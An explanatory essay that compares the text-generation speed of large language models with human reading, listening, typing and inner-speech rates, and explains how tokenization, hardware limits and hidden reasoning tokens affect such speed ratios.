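# Comparing the speed of AI text generation with human reading and thinking

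## What is being compared, and how the calculation works

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text in small pieces, one after another, at a measurable rate. People also read and type at fairly steady rates, though they type far fewer words per minute than they read. Forecasters often divide the model's rate by one of these human rates and report the result as a multiple of human speed.

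Suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second. A token is the piece of text the model produces in one step. At three-quarters of an English word per token, the model writes 75 words a second, or 4,500 a minute. An average adult reads English silently at about 238 words a minute. Dividing 4,500 by 238 gives 18.9, so the model writes about 19 times as fast as the person reads.

Dividing the two speeds is easy, but choosing which speeds to use is harder, and people can misread the resulting ratio of 19. A model that writes 19 times as fast as a programmer reads will not necessarily finish the programmer's work in a nineteenth of the time, and on some tasks it may take longer than the programmer.

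### Why forecasters want the number

The multiple helps to estimate how much human-like labour a given amount of computer hardware can supply. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that follows AI trends, gives the economic reasoning. A limited supply of workers holds back growth, but companies can double their stock of AI chips in a year, which is much faster than the human population can grow. If AI could fully stand in for people, the workforce could grow many times faster than it does today, and so could the economy. To judge how near that is, a forecaster needs to know how much human work a given stock of chips can do, which requires a way to convert machine output into human effort.

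Estimates of how much human labor AI could supply depend heavily on how many people each agent counts as. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate that the AI hardware produced through 2027 could run enough top-tier agents, each a continuously running session of a model, to supply the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. They compare only hours, so an agent that runs 168 hours a week counts as 4.2 people working 40 hours each, however fast it writes. Multiplying by a speed ratio of 19 as well would raise the lower estimate from 140 million to about 2.7 billion. Whether this extra multiplication is justified depends on what the ratio measures.

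### Tokens and words

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens before the model processes it. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and spaces affect where the text splits. In OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, one of the company's tokenizers splits the phrase "tiktoken is great!" into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". The phrase averages two tokens per word because the unfamiliar name "tiktoken" splits into three tokens and the exclamation mark is a separate token.

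Ordinary English prose needs fewer tokens. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that 100 tokens make about 75 words, or 1.33 tokens per word. An earlier OpenAI help page, *What are tokens and how to count them?*, equates about 1,500 words with 2,048 tokens, or 1.37 per word. The difference is too small to matter for what follows.

The conversion starts to matter when the text is not ordinary English. OpenAI cautions that the count varies with the model, its encoding (how it splits text into tokens) and the language. Tokenizers generally learn their pieces from text that is mostly English, so words in many other languages break into more pieces. In computer code, brackets, operators and indentation use up tokens without being words, and long variable names split into several tokens, much as "tiktoken" does. It is also unclear what counts as a word in code. At two tokens per word, a model running at 100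 tokens a second writes 50 words a second, which makes it under 13 times as fast as the reader, down from 19 times. A cleaner method is to run the text that the person reads through the model's own tokenizer and state both rates in tokens.

Even then, some of the output may never reach a reader. Reasoning models write working notes before they answer, and OpenAI counts these hidden tokens as output and bills for them. If a model writes 3,000 tokens of notes and then a 300-token answer, all at 100 tokens a second, the user waits 33 seconds for 225 words. That is an effective rate of about 410 words a minute, or 1.7 times reading speed.

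### Serial speed and throughput

Serial speed is the number of tokens per second in one stream of text, where each token depends on those before it. Throughput is the total number of tokens per second across all the streams that a set of chips runs at once. The two are easy to confuse because they have the same unit.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* calculates how much demand the world's stock of two recent Nvidia chips could serve, assuming users expect at least 35 output tokens a second. A cluster of chips that gave 1,000 users 35 tokens a second each would have a total throughput of 35,000 tokens a second. Each user would receive about 1,575 words a minute, or 6.6 times reading speed. Dividing the cluster's total throughput by one person's reading speed gives about 6,600. That is the number of people it would take to read all the text as it comes out, but no single user would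 get an answer 6,600 times sooner.

Hardware announcements tend to be about throughput. The chip maker NVIDIA describes a benchmark, AA-AgentPerf, that measures how many coding agents a system can run at once while meeting set targets for output speed and the wait for the first token. NVIDIA reports up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt on its GB300 system as on the older H200. This is the vendor's own figure, and it measures capacity. Because every agent has to meet the same speed threshold on both systems, the number of agents can rise twentyfold without any one of them running faster.

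Extra streams shorten a job only if the job can be divided. A thousand streams can translate a thousand letters in the time one stream takes to translate one, but they cannot write a single proof a thousand times faster if each step depends on the one before. The same problem could arise for whole research programmes. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, that the need to divide, coordinate and recombine work may cap the progress that even millions of virtual researchers can make. A careful forecast therefore states the number of parallel copies and the speed of each copy separately, as Dean (2025) does in *Compute Forecast*.

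Totals of tokens "processed" are a poor guide to either quantity because they mix reading with writing. A model first takes in the input many tokens at a time (prefill), then produces output one token after another (decoding). Serial speed refers to decoding. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, the seven-day average of token use as of August was 7.3 trillion for agents and 1.4 trillion for human users. More than 85% of the agents' tokens came from cached prompts, which are input that the system had stored and reused. That leaves at most about 1.1 trillion agent tokens for fresh input and new writing together.

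### The formula

The human reference rate is the number of words or tokens per second that a forecaster takes to stand for one person's reading, listening, typing or thinking. With it the calculation is:

speed ratio = serial speed ÷ human reference rate

Both rates must be in the same unit. At 1.33 tokens per word, a reader's 238 words a minute is about 317 tokens a minute, or 5.3 a second. Dividing 100 tokens a second by 5.3 again gives about 19.

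The first row of the table below is the opening example. The next four rows each change one input, and the last row changes all three. The thinking rate of 380 words a minute is the one Epoch AI uses for its count of digital workers, and the typing rate of 50 words a minute is a round figure.

| Case | Tokens per second | Tokens per word | Human words per minute | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
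| Opening example, against reading | 100 | 1.33 | 238 | 19 |
| Slower stream | 35 | 1.33 | 238 | 6.6 |
| Text that needs more tokens | 100 | 2 | 238 | 13 |
| Against thinking in words | 100 | 1.33 | 380 | 12 |
| Against typing | 100 | 1.33 | 50 | 90 |
| Slower stream, more tokens, against thinking | 35 | 2 | 380 | 2.8 |

The ratio is proportional to the serial speed and inversely proportional to the other two inputs, so modest changes that push it in the same direction multiply. None of these inputs is unreasonable, yet the results range from 2.8 to 90. Among rows that differ in only one input, the largest gap is between typing and thinking, a factor of nearly eight. Measuring the model more accurately would not narrow this gap, because it depends on which human activity is used in the denominator.

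### Three claims that one ratio can seem to support

People who quote a speed ratio may mean that a model writes faster than a person reads, that it thinks faster than a person thinks, or that it finishes work sooner than a person does. These claims need different evidence.

Showing that models write faster than people read requires only a model's serial speed, a conversion from tokens to words, and a human reading rate. Even the lowest model speed, 35 tokens per second, is well above the reading rate. This matters to anyone who must check a model's output as it appears. At 4,500 words a minute, a model writes 270,000 words in an hour, which one person would need about 19 hours to read. But this compares the model's writing with the person's reading, so it cannot show which is faster at the same activity.

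Comparing a model's thinking speed with a person's requires an estimate of how fast people think in words, which is harder to measure than reading speed because nobody can observe thought directly. The comparison also assumes that a token of model text accomplishes as much as a token of inner speech, the silent talking to oneself that is often used as a proxy for thinking. Epoch AI uses a rate of 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day, but doubts that the two kinds of token are equivalent. For example, OpenAI's model GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens to translate a text than a human translator's thinking time would suggest. For some other tasks, the reverse is true.

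In software, for example, a model may not finish sooner than a person. That depends on tokens per task, the number of tokens a model uses to complete a task that takes a person a known time. For this, Epoch AI uses software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI agents can complete. On a task that takes a human programmer an hour, GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. If it wrote them all in one stream at 100 tokens a second, it would need between 17 minutes and 2 hours 47 minutes. A model that writes 19 times as fast as people read would therefore take between 0.28 and 2.8 times as long as the programmer.

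Using the thinking rate leads to the same conclusion. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about 30,000 tokens in an hour, so the model uses roughly 3 to 33 times as many for the same job. Dividing the speed ratio of 12 by those factors gives corrected ratios of 3.6 and 0.36. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and later models may use more or fewer tokens, but the correction applies to any model.

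Finishing a job also includes time when the model writes nothing. An agent that calls a tool, such as one that runs a program, has to wait for the result. AA-AgentPerf simulates these calls with a median delay of one second, in which a model generating 100 tokens per second could have written 100 more. Real jobs can involve much longer waits. If a programmer spends 40 minutes thinking and typing and 20 minutes waiting for tests to run, a model 19 times as fast at the first part needs about 2 minutes for it. The model still waits 20 minutes for the tests, so it is only 2.7 times as fast overall. These calculations assume that the work is correct. If it isn't, the time and tokens spent fixing it should be counted too.

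Converting chips to human-equivalent workers requires the claim about finished work, because a stream that writes quickly but completes little replaces little labour. It also requires throughput, because the number of streams matters as much as the speed of each. Forecasters can count the same stream very differently. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) allots a digital employee about 57.6 million output tokens over a 160-hour month, or 100 tokens a second, the speed in the opening example. It counts such a stream as one employee, while a forecaster who treated the reading ratio as a measure of labour would count 19.

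## How fast people read, listen, type and think in words

Psychologists have timed silent reading in nearly two hundred studies, but very few have tried to time thought. Dividing either rate in words per minute by 45 gives tokens per second, assuming 1.33 tokens per word.

### Silent reading

The reading rate of 238 words a minute comes from *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools the results of 190 studies from 1901 to 2019, with 18,573 participants in all. It includes only studies in which healthy adults silently read ordinary text in their native language, with the whole text in view, for comprehension or pleasure. It leaves out proofreading and studying for facts.

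Averaging the studies with equal weight gave 238 words a minute, with a 95% confidence interval of 230 to 246. Weighting them by number of participants raised the mean to 242. A more elaborate weighting, limited to the 87 studies that reported how much their readers varied, gave 247. The results of the three methods differ by less than 4%.

Differences between readers are much larger. Most adults read English non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute, or 3.9 to 6.7 tokens a second. A model that writes 100 tokens a second is 26 times as fast as someone at the bottom of that range and 15 times as fast as someone at the top. People read fiction a little faster, averaging 260 words a minute, because its words are shorter. The participants were mostly university students. In one study that tested both groups, students averaged 248 words a minute and people from outside the university averaged 218.

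Many textbooks give 300 words a minute instead. Brysbaert traced one influential version of that figure to a table of ten readers who averaged 308. They appear to have been undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reading paragraphs of three or four sentences. Larger samples in papers from the same period, some by the same researcher, averaged between 190 and 265.

People might read too fast in a one-minute test to keep up that pace through a working day. Brysbaert checked for this by comparing short texts with long ones, including a study in which people read for 80 minutes without stopping. Results from the short tests varied more, but people read no faster in them on average, so 238 words per minute is a reasonable figure for sustained reading too.

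People cannot read much faster without missing things. Brysbaert repeats a rough calculation by the reading researcher Mark Seidenberg. The eye takes in about seven letters each time it rests on the page, and it rests about four times a second, or 1,680 letters a minute. At six characters per word, counting the space, that is 280 words a minute. Searching a page for a particular word can go much faster, and the theorist Ronald Carver put it at 650 words a minute. A programmer looking through a file for a variable name is doing something closer to searching than to reading.

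### Speaking and listening

People read aloud at 183 words a minute on average, according to Brysbaert's second meta-analysis, which covers 77 studies and 5,965 participants. Canadian students read at 203 words a minute when the instructions stressed speed and at 181 when asked to read normally. Audiobook narrators speak at 140 to 180 words a minute, and other estimates of speaking speed are similar. A speaker at 150 words a minute produces 3.3 tokens a second.

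The number of words a person says in a day depends mostly on how long they talk. Someone who talks for two hours at 150 words a minute says 18,000 words, or about 24,000 tokens. A model writing 100 tokens a second produces that many in four minutes.

Listeners can follow speech that is faster than anyone normally talks. Researchers test this by speeding up recordings and measuring how much people understand. Foulke and Sticht concluded in a 1969 review, cited by Brysbaert, that comprehension falls slowly up to about 275 words a minute and more steeply after that. Carver presented 100-word passages at speeds from about 80 to 500 words a minute, some as sound and some as text. The amount people understood per minute peaked at about 300 words a minute for both. At that speed, they understood a smaller share of each passage than at slower speeds, but they got through more passages in the same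 time.

Other experiments found that the limit was lower. Jester and Travers put the best rate for listening at 200 words a minute. In a study by King and Behnke, comprehension of a formal lecture dropped as soon as the recording was sped up, although listeners could still recall strings of digits and letters at nearly twice the original speed. Hearing words is evidently easier than following an argument, so 275 words a minute is best treated as the upper limit for fairly easy material.

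That ceiling is close to the speed of silent reading. *A Lingering Question Addressed* compared people's spontaneous reading rate with the rate at which they listen most efficiently and found the two highly similar. If reading and listening have much the same limit, it is probably set by how fast people understand language, at around 5 or 6 tokens a second.

### Typing

Typing is much slower. People average about 52 words a minute in typing tests, or 1.2 tokens a second, which makes the 100-token model 87 times as fast. Most of these tests have people copy a text, which is faster than composing one because writers spend much of their time deciding what to type. Someone who typed at 52 words a minute for eight hours would produce almost 25,000 words, far more than most people write in a day.

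### Where 380 words a minute comes from

Epoch AI uses a thinking rate of 380 words a minute, which is higher than any of the rates for ordinary speech or for reading with full understanding. Forecasters who give a source for this rate cite *The Rate of Inner Speech* (Korba, 1990), an experiment in which people solved verbal problems silently while sensors recorded activity in the muscles used for speaking. Participants then reported the words that had gone through their minds, which left out much of what a full sentence would contain. They then expanded these fragments into a complete statement of how they had solved the problem.

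The method yields two word counts for the same stretch of thought. Suppose someone solves a problem in three seconds and remembers 19 words of fragmentary inner speech, a rate of 380 words a minute. If she then needs 210 words to explain her reasoning in full, the rate for the same three seconds is 4,200 words a minute. The example is invented, but its rates match the 380 and roughly 4,200 words a minute that forecasters attribute to Korba. Korba's own summary describes the second rate as equivalent to speech at more than 4,000 words a minute.

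The higher figure, 4,000 words a minute, is the amount of speech it would take to spell out what a person in the experiment worked out in a minute. Nobody silently pronounced words at that rate, and some of the words may describe steps that the person never put into words. The choice of figure has a large effect on the speed ratio. A model that writes 100 tokens a second is 12 times as fast as a thinker at 380 words a minute, but only slightly faster than one at 4,000 words a minute, or 89 tokens a second.

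The reliability of both figures depends on the self-reports, which the muscle recordings partly check. Participants who reported more words tended to show more activity in the speech muscles, which suggests that the reports reflected something real. This link was stronger when people solved simple problems quickly. Speed and simplicity also affected how closely the short and full word counts agreed. The evidence is therefore strongest for brief, easy puzzles, but forecasters apply the rate to hours of difficult work.

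Another argument for 380 words a minute is that it is close to other human rates, such as reading at 300 and comprehension of sped-up speech at about 400. Brysbaert's review weakens this argument. Reading is at 238, and listening comprehension falls more steeply above 275, so the other rates are around 250, and 380 is about 50% higher.

Inner speech in complete sentences seems to be slower than Korba's fragments. In *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions*, Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel (2016) asked 20 young adults to say the first thing that came to mind, sometimes silently and sometimes aloud. The silent sentences were slightly but significantly faster than the spoken ones, presumably because the participants did not have to move their lips and tongue. If "slightly" meant a tenth, a person who talks at 150 words a minute would think in full sentences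 at 165, less than half of 380. The participants timed themselves, and the researchers noted that the result would need to be confirmed with physical measurements.

The table converts the main rates to tokens and compares each with a model that writes 100 tokens a second.

| Activity | Words per minute | Tokens per second | Model's speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 52 | 1.2 | 87 |
| Ordinary speech | 150 | 3.3 | 30 |
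| Reading aloud | 183 | 4.1 | 25 |
| Silent reading, non-fiction | 238 | 5.3 | 19 |
| Silent reading, fiction | 260 | 5.8 | 17 |
| Listening, before comprehension falls steeply | 275 | 6.1 | 16 |
| Inner speech, fragments | 380 | 8.4 | 12 |
| Inner speech, expanded into full statements | 4,000 | 89 | 1.1 |

### How much thinking happens in words

All the inner-speech rates apply only when people are talking to themselves. Russell Hurlburt, a psychologist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, has spent decades studying how often they do. In his method, Descriptive Experience Sampling, people carry a beeper that sounds at random during the day, and they note what was in their minds just before each beep. Within a day, an interviewer reviews the notes with them, and over several rounds they get better at describing their experience.

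*Toward a Phenomenology of Inner Speaking* (Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey, 2013) reports one such study of 30 students, chosen to represent a larger group of 407. On average, the students were silently talking to themselves in 26% of the sampled moments, but this varied widely between students. One was doing so in 75% of samples, and five were not doing so in any of the roughly ten samples taken from each.

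In about 22% of the samples, people had a definite thought without words or images, which Hurlburt calls unsymbolized thinking. In one example, a woman wonders whether her friend will pick her up in his car or his truck. She knows exactly what she is wondering, but no words for "car" or "truck" come to mind, and she does not picture either vehicle. Some people see mental images almost constantly, and others never do. Counting words misses all such thoughts, although some of them may serve the same purpose as a sentence.

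Epoch AI estimates about 240,000 tokens for an eight-hour day by assuming that the person thinks in words the whole time. If inner speech instead fills 26% of the day and runs at 150 words a minute, the total is about 25,000 tokens, roughly a tenth as many. This lower total includes only thinking that takes the form of words. Hurlburt's students were also going about their ordinary lives, and someone drafting a contract may use more inner speech.

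An earlier beeper study by Klinger and Cox found inner speech in 75% of samples, which would raise the daily total to 72,000 tokens at the same speaking pace. Hurlburt and colleagues think this figure is far too high. Klinger and Cox asked people to recall everything from their latest thought back to the earliest they could remember well, so a sample could include words from long before the beep. They also didn't give people practice in telling inner speech from wordless thought. In Hurlburt's experience, beginners often report that they were "saying" something to themselves and then cannot name the words.

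This criticism also applies to Korba's experiment. Participants who had solved a problem partly without words might have supplied words when the experimenter asked for them. Hurlburt and colleagues also found that condensed inner speech was fairly uncommon and that most people talked to themselves in complete sentences. Their finding and Korba's could both be correct if people use fragments when solving a puzzle quickly and sentences during the rest of the day. But then neither 380 words a minute nor the ordinary pace of speech would apply to all of a person's verbal thinking.

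Even the pace of inner speech is hard to establish by asking people. Most of Hurlburt's participants say that their inner voice runs at the speed of ordinary talk. In *The Pace of Inner Speech*, Schwitzgebel (2006) wondered whether they had observed this or assumed it. A woman he and Hurlburt interviewed described her inner speech as very fast but not rushed. When he said a sentence silently and then aloud, the silent version seemed faster to him as well. He also doubted that it takes ten seconds to think a thought that would take ten seconds to say, and suggested that people may be too quick to conclude that such thoughts consist of words.

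How fast inner speech feels can be an unreliable guide to its actual speed. In one of Hurlburt's cases, a man silently said two sentences, eleven words in all, in the time it took him to slam a book shut, yet they seemed to him to be at normal speed. If the book took half a second to close, the rate was 1,320 words a minute. Another participant heard three overlapping copies of her own inner voice, each repeating the same phrase, so it is unclear whether a word count should include one copy or all three.

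Researchers dispute whether some people have no inner speech at all. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2023) proposed the name anendophasia for its absence. They found that people who reported little inner speech did worse than those who reported a lot on a test of verbal working memory, the ability to hold words in mind for a short time. They were also slower and less accurate at judging whether words rhyme. Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, accepted these results as a contribution but argued that they do not show that anyone lacks inner speech entirely. Both sides cited experience sampling. *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example* replied that the method aims to describe particular experiences faithfully, which is a different goal from validating a psychological test.

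People differ widely in how much they talk to themselves, and a forecaster can rely on that without settling this dispute. The people who reported little inner speech did worse on tests that depend on remembering or comparing the sounds of words, but this doesn't show that they think more slowly in general. Dividing the model's speed by each person's own words per day would still make the model seem hundreds of times as fast as someone who rarely thinks in words.

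### Human speed in bits per second

Some researchers avoid the problem of counting words by measuring information instead. A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit of information, and a choice among eight carries three. A predictable choice carries less, so the word "America" adds almost no information after "the United States of". Entropy is the average information per item, so multiplying the entropy of a syllable by the number of syllables per second gives a rate in bits per second.

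Across languages, people speak about six syllables a second on average and convey about 35 to 40 bits a second, according to *Professional or Amateur?*, a paper on the short-term memory that holds words ready for speaking. The information rates are similar because people speak faster in languages whose syllables carry less information. For example, 7.5 syllables a second at five bits each and five syllables a second at 7.5 bits each both convey 37.5 bits a second. Sign languages seem to convey information at a similar rate, since interpreters can translate between signing and speech as people talk.

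Zheng and Meister surveyed tasks ranging from typing to perception and memory in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. They found that people process information at a much lower rate, around 10 bits a second, according to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026). They count only information that changes the outcome, so a typist's choice of key counts because it changes the text, but how hard the typist presses the key does not.

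A person typing 52 words a minute, at five characters per word, types 4.3 characters a second. If each character carries about one bit of information, a common estimate for English, that is 4.3 bits a second. A very fast typist at 120 words a minute would reach 10 bits a second. One bit is much less than the information in a random choice among 26 letters, because the earlier text makes most letters easy to guess.

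The result of converting these rates into tokens depends on how many bits a token carries. At three-quarters of a word, a token is about 3.75 characters long, so it carries 3.75 bits by the typing estimate. The speech estimate gives about 11 bits, since a person who talks at 150 words a minute produces 3.3 tokens and conveys about 37 bits each second. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about how well a listener or reader can predict what comes next. The more context a prediction uses, the less information remains in each new word. At 3.75 bits a token, Zheng and Meister's 10 bits a second equals 2.7 tokens a second, so the model that generates 100 tokens a second is about 38 times as fast as a person. At 11 bits a token, the human rate is 0.9 tokens a second and the model is about 110 times as fast.

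The rule that only outcomes count also complicates the comparison. The reasoning model in the earlier example spends 33 seconds writing 3,000 tokens of notes and a 300-token answer. At 3.75 bits per token, it produces 375 bits a second in total, but only about 34 if the notes are left out. The human figure of 10 bits a second likewise leaves out the thinking behind each action. The model is therefore 3.4 times as fast as the person if only outcomes are counted, and 38 times as fast if its notes are counted but the person's thoughts are not.

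## How fast AI systems generate text, and what sets the speed

Most of the ratios so far assume a model that writes 100 tokens a second. In early November 2026, the most capable models mostly wrote 50 to 100 tokens a second on ordinary services, according to the *LLM Leaderboard* from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The fastest model on the list wrote 1,581. Three and a half years earlier, GPT-4 wrote about 8. Most of the time goes into moving data from memory to processor and from one chip to another, so arithmetic is rarely what limits these speeds.

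### Why models read faster than they write

During prefill, the model already has all its input, so the chips can process thousands of tokens at once. During decoding, the model has to choose each token of its answer before it can choose the next, and each new token normally takes another full pass through the model.

Epoch AI worked out how long the two stages take for Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 chips. Kimi has a trillion weights, the numbers a model learns in training. At half a byte each, they take up 500 gigabytes. The rack has to move them from its memory into its processors before it can calculate with them. It can move 576 terabytes a second, a rate called its memory bandwidth, so reading all the weights once takes 0.87 milliseconds.

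For a request with 8,000 tokens of input, prefill requires one read of the weights and about 1 millisecond of arithmetic. The two can overlap, so the rack processes around 8 million input tokens a second. Generating a 1,000-token reply requires 1,000 reads of the weights, one after another, which take at least 868 milliseconds, so the output speed is at most 1,150 tokens a second. By this calculation, the model processes input about 7,000 times as fast as it generates output. A person who reads 238 words a minute and types 52 reads less than five times as fast as they type.

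### Memory bandwidth and delays between chips

During decoding, the processors finish their arithmetic before more data arrives, which leaves them idle. Operators use the idle time to serve many people at once, which engineers call batching. The rack fetches each weight once and uses it for hundreds of streams. Operators also use the spare computing capacity to run prefill for other people's requests.

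Each stream does add some data to read. The model keeps intermediate results for every earlier token in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them, and it reads this cache at every step. For Kimi, the cache for a conversation of about 8,500 tokens is roughly 265 megabytes, so a hundred users add less than 6% to the 500 gigabytes of weights. At around 870 users, the arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and further users only slow everybody down. With 25,000 tokens of input, this happens at 130 users, because the arithmetic grows faster than the reading as inputs get longer.

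Real chips fall well short of these figures. Epoch AI compared its calculation with 111 test runs of Kimi's predecessor, K2.5, and got the best match by assuming that the chips reach 30% of their rated bandwidth and lose another 5 milliseconds on every pass. The delay covers communication between chips, the scheduling of each operation and uneven sharing of the work. It alone would limit a stream to 200 passes a second, however fast the memory.

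With these corrections, a step for a rack with 100 users takes about 8.1 milliseconds: 3.1 to read the weights and caches, plus the 5 milliseconds of delay. Each user gets about 124 tokens a second. With 800 users, the step takes 9.2 milliseconds and each user gets 109 tokens a second. The rack then produces seven times as much text while each stream slows by an eighth, so operators have a strong reason to serve many users on the same chips. Kimi K2.6 on Moonshot's own service ran at only about 35 tokens a second when Epoch AI checked in spring 2026. Moonshot may have used slower chips, handled longer inputs or served more users at once.

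### The 20-millisecond estimate

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an essay from 2024, estimated the speed of a single stream by adding up the operations that have to happen in sequence. A chip does nothing useful for a language model in one clock tick, so the essay rejects the common claim that AI must think millions of times faster than a brain because a chip ticks about a billion times a second and synapses fire at most about a hundred times. On Nvidia's A100, fetching data from the nearest store on the chip takes about 30 ticks, and from the next nearest 200 to 350. Even the smallest matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a language model, takes about 4.5 microseconds, and one large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds.

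A large model has around 100 layers, and each layer needs the result of the one before it. Within a layer, at least two multiplications must also follow one another, even if the model runs the layer's two main parts side by side, as the essay assumes. That gives:

- 100 layers × 2 multiplications = 200 multiplications in sequence
- 200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds a token
- 1 second ÷ 20 milliseconds = 50 tokens a second

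This is more than nine times as fast as a person reading 5.3 tokens a second, though the essay describes it as close to human reading speed. The limit applies only to a single stream, since the chips can process many requests in the same 20 milliseconds.

Later systems have passed the estimate of 50 tokens a second by very different margins. The leading models run at about one to two times that speed. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 235 tokens a second, nearly five times the estimate, and Celeris-1, the fastest model Artificial Analysis lists, reaches 32 times the estimate.

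They could do so because 20 milliseconds was an estimate for efficient use of the chips, not a physical minimum. If an operator tolerated very poor efficiency and each multiplication took only 4.5 microseconds, 200 of them would take 0.9 milliseconds, which allows about 1,100 tokens a second. Splitting each multiplication across several chips also shortens it, until communication between the chips takes up the time saved.

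A smaller model is faster too. On a single A100 in 2023, a model with 12 billion weights generated 30 tokens a second and one with 70 million generated 530, but the smaller model is much less capable. In the discussion below the essay, its author says that an operator can always gain speed by giving up quality, for instance by removing layers.

In that discussion, an engineer who works on AI chips proposed a purpose-built machine in which every weight has its own multiplier, so the machine would never have to fetch weights. For a model with 175 billion weights, this would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one Nvidia H100, and the engineer thought it could run up to a million times as fast as a brain. The essay's author replied that a single chip with a quadrillion multipliers would cover two square kilometres. Because signals cannot cross it faster than light, its clock would be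 limited to about 300,000 ticks a second. The engineer would instead use about 10,000 smaller chips with optical links, but did not expect anyone to build the machine, because slower chips shared by many users make more money from the same amount of silicon.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding gets more than one token out of each pass. A small, fast draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass. This takes little longer than producing one token, because the main model can process them in parallel, as it does in prefill. If the draft model predicts five tokens and the main model accepts the first three, the main model supplies the fourth itself, so one pass yields four tokens.

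Epoch AI estimates that the best implementations make decoding about three times faster. Total throughput increases by a factor of only 1.6 to 2, because prefill gets no faster. On the rack with 100 users, three tokens every 8.1 milliseconds would be about 370 tokens a second for each user. The extra module need not be large. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* describes an optional one that takes a Chinese open model from 1.6 trillion weights to 1.7 trillion. The gain disappears when arithmetic is already the bottleneck, because checking guesses requires more arithmetic.

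### Speeds from 2023 to 2026

In early April 2023, GPT-4 wrote about 370 words a minute (8 tokens a second) through OpenAI's API, and GPT-3.5 wrote about 1,200 (27 tokens a second). GPT-4 was slightly slower than the 380 words a minute that forecasters use for human thinking, but within weeks it had sped up to 540 words a minute. A version of GPT-4 from November 2023 started at around 50 tokens a second and later slowed to around 20, so a ratio of AI to human speed measured in launch week could be more than double the correct figure a few months later.

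In spot checks in spring 2026, Epoch AI measured speeds of 30 to 35 tokens a second for GPT-5.5, 40 to 45 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50 to 60 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It warned that the speeds varied a good deal over time.

The table shows some of Artificial Analysis' results from early November 2026. The index is the company's score for overall ability, and the words in brackets are settings for how much a model reasons before it answers. The last column is the 375 words in a 500-token answer divided by the total time from request to last word.

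| Model | Index | Tokens per second | Seconds to first token | Seconds for a 500-token answer | Words per minute, including the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 60 | 89 | 152 | 158 | 143 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 59 | 94 | 627 | 633 | 36 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 57 | 67 | 348 | 356 | 63 |
| GPT-6 Astra (low) | 43 | 50 | 2.6 | 12.5 | 1,800 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 30 | 3.2 | 86 | 262 |
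| Claude Haiku 5.5 (max) | 36 | 235 | 280 | 282 | 80 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 14 | 428 | 0.7 | 6.6 | 3,400 |
| Mercury 2.5 | none | 1,178 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 5,600 |
| Celeris-1 | none | 1,581 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 25,000 |

No model with an index of 50 or more generated text faster than 139 tokens a second. A forecast that combines the best model's ability with the fastest model's speed describes a system that was not on the list.

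### The wait before the first token

Claude Opus 5.5 generates 94 tokens a second, but at its highest setting a user waits more than ten minutes for 375 words. Nearly all of that wait comes before the answer begins. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Terra* defines output speed as the tokens received per second after the first piece of output arrives. The user never receives the hidden reasoning tokens, so they add to the wait but don't count towards output speed.

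At its highest setting, GPT-6 Astra takes 348 seconds to begin its answer and then writes 500 tokens in about 7.5 seconds, or 67 tokens a second. If it also reasons at that rate, it generates about 23,000 hidden tokens before answering, and works at about 13 times human reading speed throughout. Counting the wait, however, the answer arrives at 63 words a minute, not much faster than a person types. At its lowest setting, the model begins answering after 2.6 seconds. A comparison of thinking speed should count the hidden tokens, while a comparison of how quickly answers arrive should include the wait.

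Some services send the user the model's reasoning before the answer, so the first token arrives quickly but is part of the reasoning. Kimi K3.1 Pro's first token took 3.2 seconds in early November. By 23 November, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* listed the time to the first token of the answer, which was 145 seconds for Kimi.

For these models, the times for a 500-token answer in the table are partly an assumption. At 30 tokens a second, Kimi could generate about 2,000 reasoning tokens plus the answer in its 86 seconds. The same calculation gives about 2,000 reasoning tokens for GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Max, which suggests that Artificial Analysis adds a standard amount of reasoning for each model. If Kimi's speed was the same in late November, its time of 145 seconds then implies about twice as many reasoning tokens.

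Even without reasoning, models take some time to start writing because of prefill, the network and the queue for a chip. This delay shows that models on working services also read much faster than they write. The input in these speed tests is 10,000 tokens long, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort, Opus 4.8 Fallback)*. The model Command A+ begins writing after 0.45 seconds, so if the leaderboard uses the same input length, it reads at least 22,000 tokens a second, compared with the 207 it writes.

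In conversation, the delay before a model responds matters more than how fast it generates text. *Ultra Instinct*, an essay from July 2025, treats this delay as a reaction time. With a delay of about half a second, a model can respond once or twice a second, while people talking to each other react five to ten times a second. A model could write 1,000 tokens a second and still be too slow to react when someone wants to interrupt.

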